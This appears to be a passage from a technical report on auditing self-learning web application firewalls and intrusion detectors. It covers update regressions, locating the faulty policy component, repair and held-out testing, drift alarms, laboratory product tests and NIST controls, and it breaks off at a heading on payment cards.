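Vendors often summarise a detector with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of legitimate traffic it lets through. Suppose the shop's old version blocked 16 of the 400 legitimate requests and the new one blocks four. Balanced accuracy rises from (93% + 96%) / 2 = 94.5% to (91% + 99%) / 2 = 95%, even though the new version now misses more than a third of the stored scripts.

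A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. The change in accuracy is the share of cases newly right minus the negative flip rate. For the shop's attacks, that is 1.75% − 3.75%, or a loss of two percentage points. Eight negative flips and no improvements would produce the same loss, as would 100 negative flips and 92 improvements, so the net figure is a poor measure of how many attacks an update has let back in.

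*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured negative flips, meaning malware that a detector caught before an update but missed afterward, in detectors updated with three months of new apps at a time. On one dataset, a neural network trained only on each new batch newly missed an average of 3.2% of malware after an update. For one simpler model, the figure reached 6.4%. Three of the five methods designed to prevent forgetting did slightly worse on this measure than training only on each new batch. Retraining on all past data reduced the figure to 1.2%. These rates may not carry over to a WAF, which inspects web requests rather than app files, but they suggest that an auditor should expect some newly missed attacks after an ordinary update, even if no attacker influenced it.

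Average accuracy can hide a loss that affects only a small part of the test. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, trained a detector on CICIDS2017 in four stages. When they updated it only on each stage's new data, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, a drop that would be obvious on a dashboard. In another experiment, they tampered with the stored examples that the detector reused in training. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but 95% to 100% of one targeted kind of traffic got through.

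### A study of replacing deployed detectors

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a retrained intrusion detector should replace the one in use. The main experiments use one kind of attack from each of three public datasets of labelled traffic: CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT.

Each test stream had 100 windows of 128 connections. Over the first 80 windows, the researchers gradually replaced the old traffic mix with a new one. When three windows in a row looked unusual, the software trained a new detector on current traffic. The researchers used identical streams to compare always deploying the new detector with never updating. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different random samples.

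On ToN-IoT, the effect of always deploying the new detector depended on preprocessing, the step that rescales raw measurements before a model uses them. When the researchers let each detector calculate its scaling from its own training data, always deploying raised balanced accuracy by 1.03 points compared with never updating. In their early results, each new detector had to use the scaling calculated for the old one, and always deploying lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points on the same streams.

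The new detectors also had less training data, with 512 examples each of attacks and harmless traffic, compared with 2,000 each for the old detector. The researchers first tested the effect of this on traffic that didn't change, so there was nothing to gain from updating. Always deploying the new detector lowered performance by 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 points on the three datasets. When the new detectors also had 2,000 examples of each class, the average differences were close to zero, at +0.19, −0.02 and −0.01.

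They then made the same change with gradually shifting traffic. The table shows the effect of training each new detector on 2,000 examples per class instead of 512.

| Dataset | Gain in balanced accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.53 points | 10.18% → 9.87% | 5.44% → 4.70% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.67 points | 2.14% → 2.49% | 31.20% → 27.51% |
| ToN-IoT | 0.38 points | 2.84% → 2.66% | 28.39% → 27.81% |

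The researchers decided beforehand that gains below half a point would not matter in practice, and the ToN-IoT result falls below that threshold. An earlier run had given larger gains on two datasets (0.82 points on CICIDS2017 and 1.00 on ToN-IoT). They then discovered that identical records could appear in both the training and the test data, and prevented this overlap in the final run. They don't claim that the duplicates caused the difference.

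Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The detectors missed slightly more attacks on UNSW-NB15, the dataset where balanced accuracy improved most. The researchers acknowledge that false alarm rates near 30% are far too high for real use. The study is better evidence about how to compare detectors than about how well any product works.

#### Replays of real traffic

The same study has good evidence for updating. In thirteen replays of recorded traffic in its original order, always deploying the new detector never did worse overall than never updating. In the seven replays of the final series, it gained between 0.9 and 36 points. Four of the seven old detectors had a balanced accuracy below 60% on the later traffic, when guessing would give 50%. An organisation that stops its firewall from learning because it fears opening new gaps could therefore end up with more gaps than it avoids.

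The researchers acknowledge that thirteen replays can't show how often updates do harm. In the early experiments with shifting traffic, deploying every update had done the most harm on the ToN-IoT dataset, but the researchers couldn't replay that dataset in order because it has no timestamps.

The study also doesn't test whether an update can make a detector worse at catching one attack family while improving it overall. Its detectors only distinguish attacks from harmless traffic, and each main experiment has a single kind of attack. Some replays contain several kinds, but their results are reported as one balanced accuracy. A new detector could gain 30 points by learning to catch this week's attack even if it no longer catches last week's. The researchers also assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data. The findings are therefore consistent with the shop's loss of stored scripts,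 which only results for each family would reveal.

### Finding the update and the part responsible

The shop's auditor knows that the WAF began admitting the 12 stored scripts at some point in the last 30 nights. The auditor can find the night in about five tests by testing the version from the middle of the period, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This can mislead if the WAF stopped blocking the scripts, relearned to block them and then stopped again, because the search finds only one of the changes.

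Sending 12 scenarios takes seconds, so it is usually better to test every stored version if a script can load them, which takes 360 requests for the 30 nights. The auditor can extend this to a grid with a row for each version and a column for each attack family. Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, do something similar with 48 combinations of attack, attack pattern and network size. After each update, they compare the detector's score on every earlier combination with its score just after it learned that combination, then average the differences. Averaging doesn't suit an auditor looking for a single loss, because with 47 earlier combinations, a fall from a perfect score to zero on one of them would lower the average by only about two points.

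The grid also shows how the loss happened. If the number of blocked scripts drops from 12 to zero overnight, one update is probably responsible. A slow decline over two weeks is more typical of gradual poisoning or of a model training on its own mistakes. To catch a slow decline, the auditor should compare each version's result with the best earlier one, not just the previous night's, as Ghiani and colleagues do when they measure forgetting.

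#### Swapping one part at a time

Once the auditor has found the night, the next step is to find which part of the policy opened the gap. The auditor takes the new version, puts back one old part at a time (the rules, model, thresholds or exceptions), and resends the 12 scripts. The auditor should also do the reverse and put each new part into the old version, because two parts may be involved:

| Cause of the gap | One old part in the new version | One new part in the old version |
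|---|---|---|
| One part | Restoring that part closes the gap | Adding that part opens the gap |
| Two parts that only open it together | Restoring either part closes the gap | Neither part opens it alone |
| Two parts that can each open it | Neither part closes it alone | Adding either part opens the gap |

For example, suppose the old model gave the scripts an attack score of 0.9 and the WAF blocked anything above 0.5. The new model gives them 0.6, and the new threshold is 0.7. Restoring either the old model or the old threshold would block the scripts, so they get through only because both changed. An auditor who restored just the old threshold might blame the threshold change alone and overlook the large drop in the model's score.

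Four parts, each old or new, make 16 combinations, including the two complete versions. Testing the other 14 with 12 scripts takes only 168 requests, so the auditor may as well test every combination.

Some parts don't work properly when separated. The ToN-IoT result shows how badly a model can perform with another model's scaling, so the auditor should move a model and its preprocessing together. A threshold may not carry over either, since a score of 0.7 may mean different things in different models. If a combination starts blocking ordinary requests that both complete versions admit, the parts are probably incompatible, and the result is little help in finding the cause.

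In the shop's case, suppose that restoring the old exceptions blocks all 12 scripts again, and restoring any other single part does not. The WAF added 16 exceptions that night. If only one is responsible, the auditor can find it in four tests by removing half of the remaining candidates each time. In this example, it exempts the product-review field from script checks. The auditor should then be able to tell from the training records whether ordinary reviews led the WAF to add it or someone planted the requests behind it.

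Sometimes a reloaded old version admits an attack that, according to the log, it blocked at the time. This means the saved files don't contain everything that decided the outcome. The WAF's own software may have changed since, or the WAF may have lost an outside source of data, such as a list of hostile addresses.

#### Stepping through a decision

Swapping parts is less informative when a policy is a single neural network that responds to a series of events. Hammar and Stadler (2022) presented an early tool for this problem in *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies*. They argued that averages over many simulated attacks don't show how a policy behaves in unusual cases. Their tool works like a software debugger, letting the user stop an attack at any step and see what the defending system has observed and how likely it is to act.

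In the demonstration, a port scan caused a spike in the measurements the policy relied on, and the policy very probably responded. A ping scan, which finds the machines that answer a simple message, did not change those measurements, so the policy did not detect it. Restoring an earlier version or lowering a threshold would not fix a gap like that, because the scan does not affect the measurements the policy uses.

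## Repairing the policy and testing again

The shop's auditor has found that the WAF now lets through 12 stored scripts it used to block, all because of one exception that turns off script checks for the product-review field. The shop can roll back the policy, add a fixed rule, retrain the model or stop the WAF from adapting. Before changing anything, it should save the logs from the nights when the exception was in force, because it will need them to find out whether a real attacker used the gap.

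### Four ways to close a gap

Rolling back is quick because the shop has already tested the old version. Going back the full 30 nights would block the 15 attacks that the updates let in, but it would let seven others back in and raise the number of wrongly blocked legitimate requests from four in 400 to 16, four times the shop's limit. Removing only the exception avoids most of this harm. However, the WAF may have added the exception because legitimate reviews looked like scripts, in which case removing it would block those customers' reviews again.

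The learning software can also recreate the exception, because it will receive the same sort of traffic tomorrow. *WAPP* lists the minimum number of observations that several commercial firewalls require before learning: 50 for Imperva, 100 for Avi and 400 for FortiWeb. A field that receives 200 such reviews a night would reach all three minimums within two nights. The shop therefore has to delete the training records behind the exception or lock the setting so the software can't change it.

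The learning software may not alter a fixed rule. Such a rule suits the harmful upload that the new version also admits and that must be blocked immediately. Someone must write the rule, test it once against the attack and check which legitimate requests it blocks. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications*, a 2018 paper, describes rule tuning as time-consuming and error-prone, and administrators have to do it separately for each application.

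Fixed rules also disappear over time. In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, Isidoro Román (2026) compares Suricata with an open-source intrusion detector that he built for small organisations. With 50,010 current rules, Suricata raised no alerts on a recording of botnet traffic from 2011. He attributes this to maintainers retiring rules for old threats. The shop should record which gap each rule closes, so that nobody deletes it when clearing out old rules.

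Retraining makes sense when the model itself has gone wrong. It needs labelled examples and a full retest, and the model may forget older attacks. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, measured this forgetting in detectors that they updated using only recent traffic, on the assumption that an organisation can't keep its old data. In one test on CICIDS2017, the recent traffic contained new kinds of attack:

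| Detector | Old attacks detected | New attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 99.98% | 40.34% |
| After plain retraining on recent traffic | 10.37% | 98.30% |
| After an update with SSF, an earlier method | 99.02% | 56.96% |
| After an update with DriftXpert, the paper's method | 75.35% | 98.80% |

DriftXpert keeps the new model close to the old one, partly by averaging their weights, but it still missed a quarter of the old attacks. In a trial on a large company's traffic, it detected 96% of the old attacks but flagged about 20% of the older harmless traffic, compared with 3% for a detector trained on that traffic. A shop that has kept its old attacks and legitimate requests should retrain on both.

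Stopping adaptation prevents the software from opening new gaps but leaves existing ones open. It is useful for a few days while the shop looks for a cause. Over a longer period, the policy becomes outdated. In the replays by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, updating never did worse overall than keeping the old detector.

The simplest repair for the stored scripts is probably to remove the one exception and lock that field, while letting the WAF keep learning elsewhere. The 21 attacks that both versions let through need a new rule or retraining, unless an even older version blocks them.

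### Checking the logs for real attacks

Anyone could have used the gap while the exception was in force. To look for real attacks, the auditor takes all requests to the review field from those nights, removes the test requests, and sends the rest through the repaired policy on the frozen copy. Any request that the repaired policy blocks is a suspected attack that the live WAF let through.

Suppose the exception lasted 20 nights, customers wrote 300 reviews a night, and the repaired policy wrongly blocks 1% of reviews. Someone then has to read about 60 harmless reviews, plus any attacks.

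Many web servers log a request's address but not its body, which contains the text of a review. The shop may still find the attack in its own database, because a stored script stays there until someone deletes it. Until then, the script will keep running in customers' browsers, even after the shop repairs the WAF.

Finding nothing is weak evidence that no attack got through if the logs cover only part of the period, or if the repaired policy recognises only the variants the auditor tried. If the search finds a real attack, the shop has to investigate it as a security incident and remove that request from the training data.

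### Dividing the scenarios

After the repair, the WAF should block all 12 scripts. This is weak evidence that the gap is closed, because a careless rule that matched the exact text of those 12 would pass the same test. A retrained model may also have memorised them. To measure the repair, the auditor needs scenarios that had no influence on it, so the shop should keep three sets:

- The repair set is open to the developers and the learning software. It contains the attacks that got through and as many variants as the developers want.
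- The regression set runs at every update. Each closed gap contributes a few scenarios, and the set also includes attacks from every family and legitimate requests that the WAF once blocked. It shows whether an old gap has reopened, but it can't measure the miss rate, since people have adjusted the policy until it passed.
- The held-out set stays with the auditor, who uses it to judge whether a finished repair meets the requirement sheet.

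All variants of one template belong in the same set. If the developers have seen 39 variants, the fortieth is hardly new to them.

A held-out set can lose its value even if the developers see only a pass or a fail. Suppose they try ten different repairs that each miss 5% of stored scripts, and the auditor tests each repair with the same 59 held-out scripts. A single repair has about a 5% chance of blocking all 59. If the repairs' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the ten blocks them all is 39%, and the shop would probably choose that one. The auditor should therefore use the regression and repair sets to choose a repair, then test only that repair on the held-out set.

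Whenever the auditor shows the developers a missed attack from the held-out set, its scenario moves to the repair set and a new one replaces it. Renewing the held-out set takes a lot of work, because testing the 5% limit for stored scripts requires 59 working attacks. Producing them would take between 92 and 281 candidates at the success rates that Karakoc and Yilmaz's generators achieved on database attacks. After renewing the set, the auditor should also run the old policy version on it, because results from two different sets aren't directly comparable.

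Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, shows that the way records are divided for testing can change which detector ranks higher. He put the same 1.6 million records from CICIDS2017 in two different orders and held out the same positions for testing each time. The two test portions shared only a third of their records. Attacks made up 68% of one and 25% of the other, and the ranking of two detectors reversed. On the records that both portions contained, the same detector led under both orders.

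Holding out whole kinds of attack is also useful. Isidoro Román trained a classifier on three days of CICIDS2017 and kept Wednesday's data out of training. On unseen data from the training days, 99% of its alerts were correct and it caught 98% of attacks. On Wednesday, whose denial-of-service attacks appear on no other day, no threshold let it catch 95% of attacks while keeping 99% of its alerts correct. A random division of the same data would have hidden this problem. Román calls generalising to these attacks mathematically impossible, which is too strong, since a detector can catch a new attack that resembles an old one.

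### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers can train an attacking program and a detector against each other instead of waiting for an audit. Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) did this for an intrusion detector in *Adapting Under Fire*. The attacker learns to alter packets so that the detector classifies them as harmless. A defending program then updates the detector, and the attacker trains again against the updated version.

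The defender can update the detector using a random selection of recent examples, the examples the detector is least sure about, a mixture of typical and unusual examples, or the detector's own predictions as labels. Random examples and those the detector was least sure about gave the best average rewards, while using its own predictions as labels gave by far the worst. The researchers recommend a small random selection when time is short.

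They report a 30% gain in accuracy from two or three updates with 25–30 examples each. In the detailed results, accuracy rose from 62–65% to 87–92%, depending on the learning algorithm, a gain of about 22 to 30 percentage points.

The gain shrank when the attacker trained again. On CICIDS2017, the first round of attacks had cut accuracy to 64–69%. After the defender's updates, another round cut it only to 76–78%. On a second dataset, of household device traffic, attacks cut balanced accuracy to 68–70% before the updates and 66–68% after them. Even without an attack, the updated detectors scored 8 to 15 points lower than the originals.

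In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) made the test harder by training several attackers and rewarding each for behaving differently from the others. In one experiment, four attackers took turns, and the defender retrained after each. The attackers cut average accuracy to 89%, 35%, 7% and 4% in turn, and retraining restored it to between 88% and 98% each time.

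Rivas and Piplai conclude that the defender learns to stop the attacks it has seen but remains vulnerable to new ones. Another of their experiments suggests a wider problem, because the first attacker cut accuracy to 89%, 32% and 5% in three consecutive turns even though the defender retrained between them. The attackers change the numbers that represent a packet, and the paper describes no check that the altered packets would still do harm. The figures are therefore better evidence about the model than about a firewall on a real network.

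The part of ML Defender relevant to this section is mainly a proposal, but Isidoro Román has built the detector. It combines fixed rules with a learned classifier and blocks the addresses of suspected attackers. In one test, it caught all 646 malicious connections in a selection from the 2011 botnet recording, with two false alarms. A later measurement in the same paper showed that the detections on that traffic came from the fixed rules, not the learned classifier.

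He has proposed, but not built, a loop in which an AI agent generates attacks, the detector captures the traffic, and the classifier retrains on it. The loop would reject any update that made results on a frozen "golden set" more than 2% worse. This safeguard is sensible, but the limit needs to apply to each attack family. The shop's misses rose from 28 to 36 in 400, exactly two percentage points, so a limit on the overall rate would have allowed the update that made the classifier miss stored scripts.

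These loops leave several things untested. In both studies by Rivas and colleagues, the defender's rewards depend on its accuracy against true labels, so it learns about its misses in a way that a live firewall can't. The attacker can make only the changes its designers gave it, so it can't find gaps that require other changes. It also doesn't plant training examples over weeks or look for a bad exception elsewhere in the policy. Good results in the loop show only that a detector does well against the attacker it trained with, so the shop should judge it on held-out scenarios from an unrelated generator.

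### How often to audit

Suppose audits take place every *T* days and each one finds a given gap with probability *d*. If the gap is equally likely to open at any time, the next audit is *T*/2 days away on average. It takes an average of 1/*d* audits to find the gap, and each one after the first adds *T* days. The expected delay is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

A thorough audit every 90 days that finds the gap half the time has an expected delay of 90 × 1.5 = 135 days. A small nightly test with a 10% chance of finding it has an expected delay of 9.5 days. Some gaps last much longer. One in eight would survive three of the quarterly audits, and about one in 20 would survive four weeks of nightly tests. Reading the results and making the repair add to these delays.

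The nightly test in this example may use many more scenarios in total. It is fairer to compare schedules that use the same number, such as 720 every 90 days or eight a night:

| Schedule | Expected delay, reach of 10% | Expected delay, reach of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 720 scenarios every 90 days | 45 days | 130 days |
| 8 fresh scenarios every night | 1.3 days | 125 days |

Spreading the tests out reveals wide gaps much sooner but makes little difference for narrow ones. The shop can find narrow gaps sooner only by using more scenarios or a better search.

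All these figures assume fresh scenarios in every run. If the shop repeats the same scenarios each night, a test with a 10% chance of finding the gap either finds it on the first night or never does. Repeating the regression set is still worthwhile, because it catches the return of a known gap at once. The nightly run should contain both fresh scenarios and the regression set, and the shop has to keep both out of the training data.

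### Drift alarms between audits

A drift alarm is software that monitors traffic or a model's behaviour for changes. If it goes off, the shop can run the next test sooner. Two such detectors from 2026 work without labels showing which traffic is harmful.

DriftXpert, a system by Zha and colleagues, clusters older traffic by the numbers a neural network computes just before it classifies a connection. It measures how far each connection lies from the centre of its cluster, and counts a connection as an outlier if that distance exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations. The software divides the share of outliers in recent traffic by the share in older traffic. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the operator decides how far above 1 it must rise to set off the alarm.

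In the company trial, the cluster that changed most had 39 outliers among 4,265 older connections and 1,926 among 10,326 recent ones, a rate 20.4 times as high. Analysts would have to label only the 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections from the second month (3%) that differed from the first month's traffic.

*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence instead. For each new connection, the software counts how many reference examples of the predicted class the model was at least as unsure about. If 19 of 999 reference examples meet that condition, the connection gets a *p*-value of (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. Low values mean that the model is unusually unsure, and the software uses them to detect drift in each batch of traffic. It then retrains the model on recent data. The researchers report that the software detected changes in traffic and triggered retraining in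 tests with ten household devices under simulated attacks.

Neither alarm shows that a detector has become worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compares a model's accuracy before and after several changes in its data. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on one dataset, fell by 1.5 on another, and rose by 9.5 on a third. An alarm on the third dataset would have signalled a real change that needed no repair.

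Alarms can also come late or not at all. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a standard method that compares the distribution of each feature caught 30% of the smallest changes, after about seven days, and 90% of the largest, after two days. Another common method missed every change. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports better results, detecting 91.5% of changes with a false alarm rate of 1.2%, but on generated signals. At that rate, an hourly check would still give about two false alarms a week.

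The more serious problem for an audit is a policy that fails while the traffic stays the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that software without labels can detect only changes in the inputs, so it can't detect that the same inputs now call for a different decision. Attackers can exploit this. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that this software is blind to attacks that leave the overall pattern of inputs unchanged. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that a detector's decision boundary can become wrong without any visible change in the data.

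The shop's exception is an even simpler case, in which the policy stopped checking one field. Customers wrote the same kinds of review before and after that night, so a traffic alarm had no change to detect. FIRCE's method would not have helped either, because the model's confidence in its verdicts had not dropped.

An alarm based on errors would be more useful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one that goes off only when a model's error rate rises too far above its original level. Estimating the error rate requires knowing the right answers for at least some cases. If only one in 100,000 admitted requests is an attack, labelling a random sample won't find many attacks. Test scenarios come with the right answers, so a nightly test can serve as the error alarm.

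The shop can also set an alarm for policy changes, which are easier to watch than traffic. Any new exception, wider allowlist entry or higher threshold should trigger the regression set, then new scenarios for the fields and attack families it affects. If the WAF holds each change until those tests finish, a failed test can keep the change off the live site.

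## Where these audits fit in security evaluation

A company that runs a learning firewall probably pays for other security tests already. It may hire people to break in once a year, run simulated attacks every week, and use a laboratory's ratings to choose products. Most of these tests reveal little about rules the firewall creates after the test ends.

| Practice | What it tests | How often | Value once the policy has changed |
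|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Whether skilled people can break into one organisation's systems | Often yearly | Little for the firewall, though faults elsewhere may remain |
| Breach and attack simulation | Whether working defences stop attacks from a library | As often as nightly | Little, but the next run can follow soon |
| Security chaos engineering | Whether defences notice a fault that someone introduces on purpose | From one exercise to a continuous programme | Little until someone repeats the experiment |
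| Laboratory product test | How one version of a product handles a common set of attacks | Once per edition, with some retests | None for rules learned since |
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Which steps of a known attacker's method a product reports | In separate rounds | Little, and rounds aren't comparable |
| Audit of a self-adapting firewall | Which attacks a policy version wrongly admits, and which update opened the gap | At intervals, with small tests at each update | Good only if someone tests each update |

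### Tests of an organisation's own defences

In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They need only one way in, so they rarely count how many attacks the web application firewall (WAF) would have blocked. Because the client hired them to find faults in the application behind the WAF, they may also ask to be exempted from it, in which case a clean report is no evidence about the WAF.

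Breach and attack simulation comes closer to a regular audit. Software runs attacks from a library against a company's working defences and records which ones they stop. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) summarises results from Picus Labs, part of a company that sells such simulations. In the first half of 2026, Picus ran more than 338 million of them in production environments. It reports that defences blocked 69% of the attackers' actions on average, up from 62%, but only 37% when the attacker was already inside the network. Picus used a different method to measure the 37% figure, which may explain part of the gap.

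These are the vendor's own figures, and they cover defenses ranging from firewalls to the protection on employees' computers, so they don't give a miss rate for any firewall. The number of simulations is also a poor guide to how many different attacks Picus tried.

The defences blocked a well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when it used its most familiar method, but only 17% and 3% of the time when it used two less recognisable ones. Picus attributes the difference to signatures. An attack library can also over-represent famous versions of attacks, so it is better for checking that old protections still work than for finding new gaps.

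#### The port changes a firewall missed

Chaos engineering began at Netflix, where engineers caused small failures on purpose to see whether their systems coped. Aaron Rinehart applied it to security at UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer. In Snyk's podcast interview *Security Chaos Engineering*, he explains that a chaos experiment, unlike an attack simulation, introduces a single fault, such as an open network port that should be closed, and checks whether the defences respond. He prefers one change at a time because it is hard to tell what caused what in a large system.

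Rinehart's best-known experiment made unauthorised port changes on the company's Amazon cloud systems. The team expected the firewalls to catch every change, but he recalls that they did so about 60% of the time. He gives no counts, but agrees when the interviewer asks whether he means that 60% of the set-ups caught the change. The result slide in a talk by Rinehart (2020) gives no percentage, but it supports the main finding that the firewall did not detect or block the change on every instance. The slide gives the cause as one team's security policy, which did not match the standard.

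The 60% is therefore a rough figure from the tool's inventor, who later co-founded a company selling similar tools. Some set-ups had the right policy and others had an outdated one, so repeating the test on the same set-up would probably have given the same result. This means the figure isn't the chance that a firewall catches a port change.

The experiment is still good evidence that a policy can fail in places without anyone noticing. An inexpensive configuration tool caught every change, which the team hadn't expected. The security staff received an alert but couldn't tell which machine it came from. Rinehart estimates that identifying the machine could have taken 30 minutes to three hours in a real incident. The team fixed the problem by adding details to the alerts.

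An auditor who plants gaps in a copy of a WAF policy is doing something similar to Rinehart's port changes, but to test the scenarios rather than the defences. Working on a copy can still affect the live system. Rinehart also describes a bank that shut down a component in its test environment and, because of a configuration mistake, took down the live system too.

### Laboratory tests of products

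A laboratory sends the same attacks to several products so that buyers can compare the products. RFC 9411, by Balarajah and colleagues, is mostly about speed but includes a security test. It calls for attacks on at least 500 known high-severity vulnerabilities, none more than ten calendar years old. Testers must report how many attacks the device blocked and how many it didn't, but naming the unblocked ones is optional. Without those names, a buyer can't tell whether the missed attacks are unrelated or all belong to one family.

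The security test must use the same device configuration as the speed tests, so a strict test runs with machine learning off. The result therefore applies only to the firewall without its learned part.

NetSecOPEN, a non-profit organisation, runs a testing programme based on this method. According to VIAVI Solutions' *Benchmarking Network Security Device Performance with Open Standards*, the programme adds malware, disguised attacks and traffic typical of particular industries. Mitchell (2025), in *SonicWall maintains perfect threat efficacy in firewall testing*, reports the firewall maker SonicWall's announcement that it blocked 100% of threats for a second year. A university laboratory in New Hampshire ran the tests, but this account of them comes from SonicWall.

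#### Seven firewalls and two retests

The most detailed recent comparison is NSS Labs' *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Test Report* (2025). NSS Labs tested seven firewalls at the request of CyberRatings.org, a non-profit, and vendors could not pay to be included or left out. The tests used 3,326 exploits (attacks on specific software weaknesses), 11,311 malware samples, 6,603 legitimate samples, and 5,752 variations in 53 categories designed to evade detection.

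| Firewall | Malware blocked | Exploits blocked | Resistance to disguised exploits | Overall score | False positive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 99.28% | 99.91% | 100% | 99.59% | 99.36% |
| Forcepoint | 99.94% | 99.13% | 100% | 99.53% | 92.11% |
| Versa Networks | 99.01% | 99.85% | 100% | 99.43% | 99.64% |
| Juniper Networks | 98.71% | 99.61% | 100% | 99.16% | 98.46% |
| Fortinet | 98.48% | 99.82% | 60% | 79.19% | 99.42% |
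| Cisco | 77.49% | 92.99% | 40% | 57.34% | 80.31% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 92.74% | 99.37% | 0% | 46.37% | 99.67% |

The overall scores fit a simple formula. Multiply each block rate by the firewall's resistance to disguised attacks of that kind, then average the results for malware and exploits. All seven firewalls had 100% resistance to disguised malware, so the calculation for Palo Alto Networks is

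(92.74% × 100% + 99.37% × 0%) / 2 = 46.37%.

That firewall stopped nearly all of the attacks in their plain form, not just half of them, but NSS Labs found disguises that got past it and could be applied to almost any exploit. A simple average of the two block rates would have been 96%. The heavy penalty is reasonable because an attacker who knows a disguise that works will keep using it.

Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks issued fixes within days. NSS Labs retested both products, and *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025) gave the new scores 20 days after the first ones. Fortinet rose from 79.24% to 99.24% (the release gives its old score as 0.05 points higher than the original report does), and Palo Alto Networks rose from 46.37% to 96.07%. Fortinet's improvement came from a new signature package alone, so a buyer who recorded only the firewall's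 model could not have told which score applied.

The retests used the same data as the original tests, so they show less about ways of disguising attacks that the laboratory hadn't tried. Palo Alto Networks also submitted a pre-release version, so most customers were still running an earlier one. NSS Labs allows this if the vendor plans to release the version within 90 days.

An update can also make a score worse. NSS Labs warns that rapid product improvements may introduce bugs that weaken protection, so it recommends regular testing. In Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*, Vikram Phatak, who heads both organisations, says of firewalls that "sometimes that evolution takes a wrong turn".

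#### Twelve cloud WAFs

SecureIQLab, another independent laboratory, tested the products closest to the shop's WAF. According to its own announcement, it sent 1,608 attack payloads and 1,487 benign requests to 12 cloud services that protect web applications and their programming interfaces. The average overall score was 86.80%, up from 74.51% in the previous edition. The two editions covered different groups of vendors, so the increase doesn't show that any product improved.

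The averages also hide complete failures. In the category covering requests for somebody else's data, such as a customer asking to see another customer's order, the average score was 58.3%, but six products scored 100% and four scored zero. False blocks also varied widely. Of the 1,452 benign requests that SecureIQLab counted when measuring them, four products blocked none, the median was nine, and the worst product blocked 275, or 18.9%.

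### MITRE's open-book evaluations

MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government, has tested security products since 2018 by imitating real groups of attackers. The method suits products that watch computers and networks for signs of an intruder better than it suits firewalls that have to decide whether to allow each request. According to IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an article in a German trade magazine, MITRE repeats a group's documented methods with the same tools in the same order, and records whether each product reported each step and how informative the report was.

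The article calls MITRE's evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attackers months in advance, so vendors can tune their products for them. Vendors can also change settings during the test, as long as MITRE marks the affected results. A detection that appears only after such a change shows that the vendor can configure the product to catch an attack the vendor already knows about. An auditor of a learning firewall usually wants to know what the firewall catches without such tuning.

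MITRE publishes no scores or rankings, so someone else calculated any "100% detection" figure in an advertisement. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so a careless calculation could give more than 100%. MITRE has changed its measures several times since then, so results from different rounds can't show whether a product improved.

Several large vendors have recently withdrawn, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026). CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are among the vendors turning to PIVOT, a new programme from the British laboratory SE Labs, according to Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026). PIVOT is meant to show how far an attacker gets and what the defenders can see, as well as what the product detects. SE Labs plans to publish the first public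 results in early 2027.

### What rules require

#### US federal controls

US federal agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, which many other organisations use voluntarily. NIST also publishes baselines, which are default selections for systems of low, moderate and high impact. These controls matter most for a learning firewall:

| Control | What the organisation must do | Baselines that include it |
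|---|---|---|
| SI-4(9) | Test intrusion-monitoring tools at a frequency it chooses | None |
| SI-6 | Verify that chosen security functions work correctly, and alert someone if they don't | High |
| CA-7 | Monitor continuously whether its controls are effective, using measures and intervals it chooses | All |
| CA-8 | Carry out penetration tests at a frequency it chooses | High |
| CM-3(2) | Test and document changes before completing them | Moderate and high |

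SI-4(9) is the closest control to an audit for silent failures, but an agency has to add it voluntarily, and a few test alerts once a year could satisfy it. SI-6 is more promising for a firewall that keeps changing, because the organisation chooses when to require the check, such as at a restart, and could include every policy update. The organisation also decides what happens after a failed check. Shutting down a WAF either takes the site offline or leaves it unprotected, so returning to the last policy version that passed is usually better.

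None of these controls sets a maximum miss rate. An agency that wants one has to write it into its own requirements.

#### Payment cards

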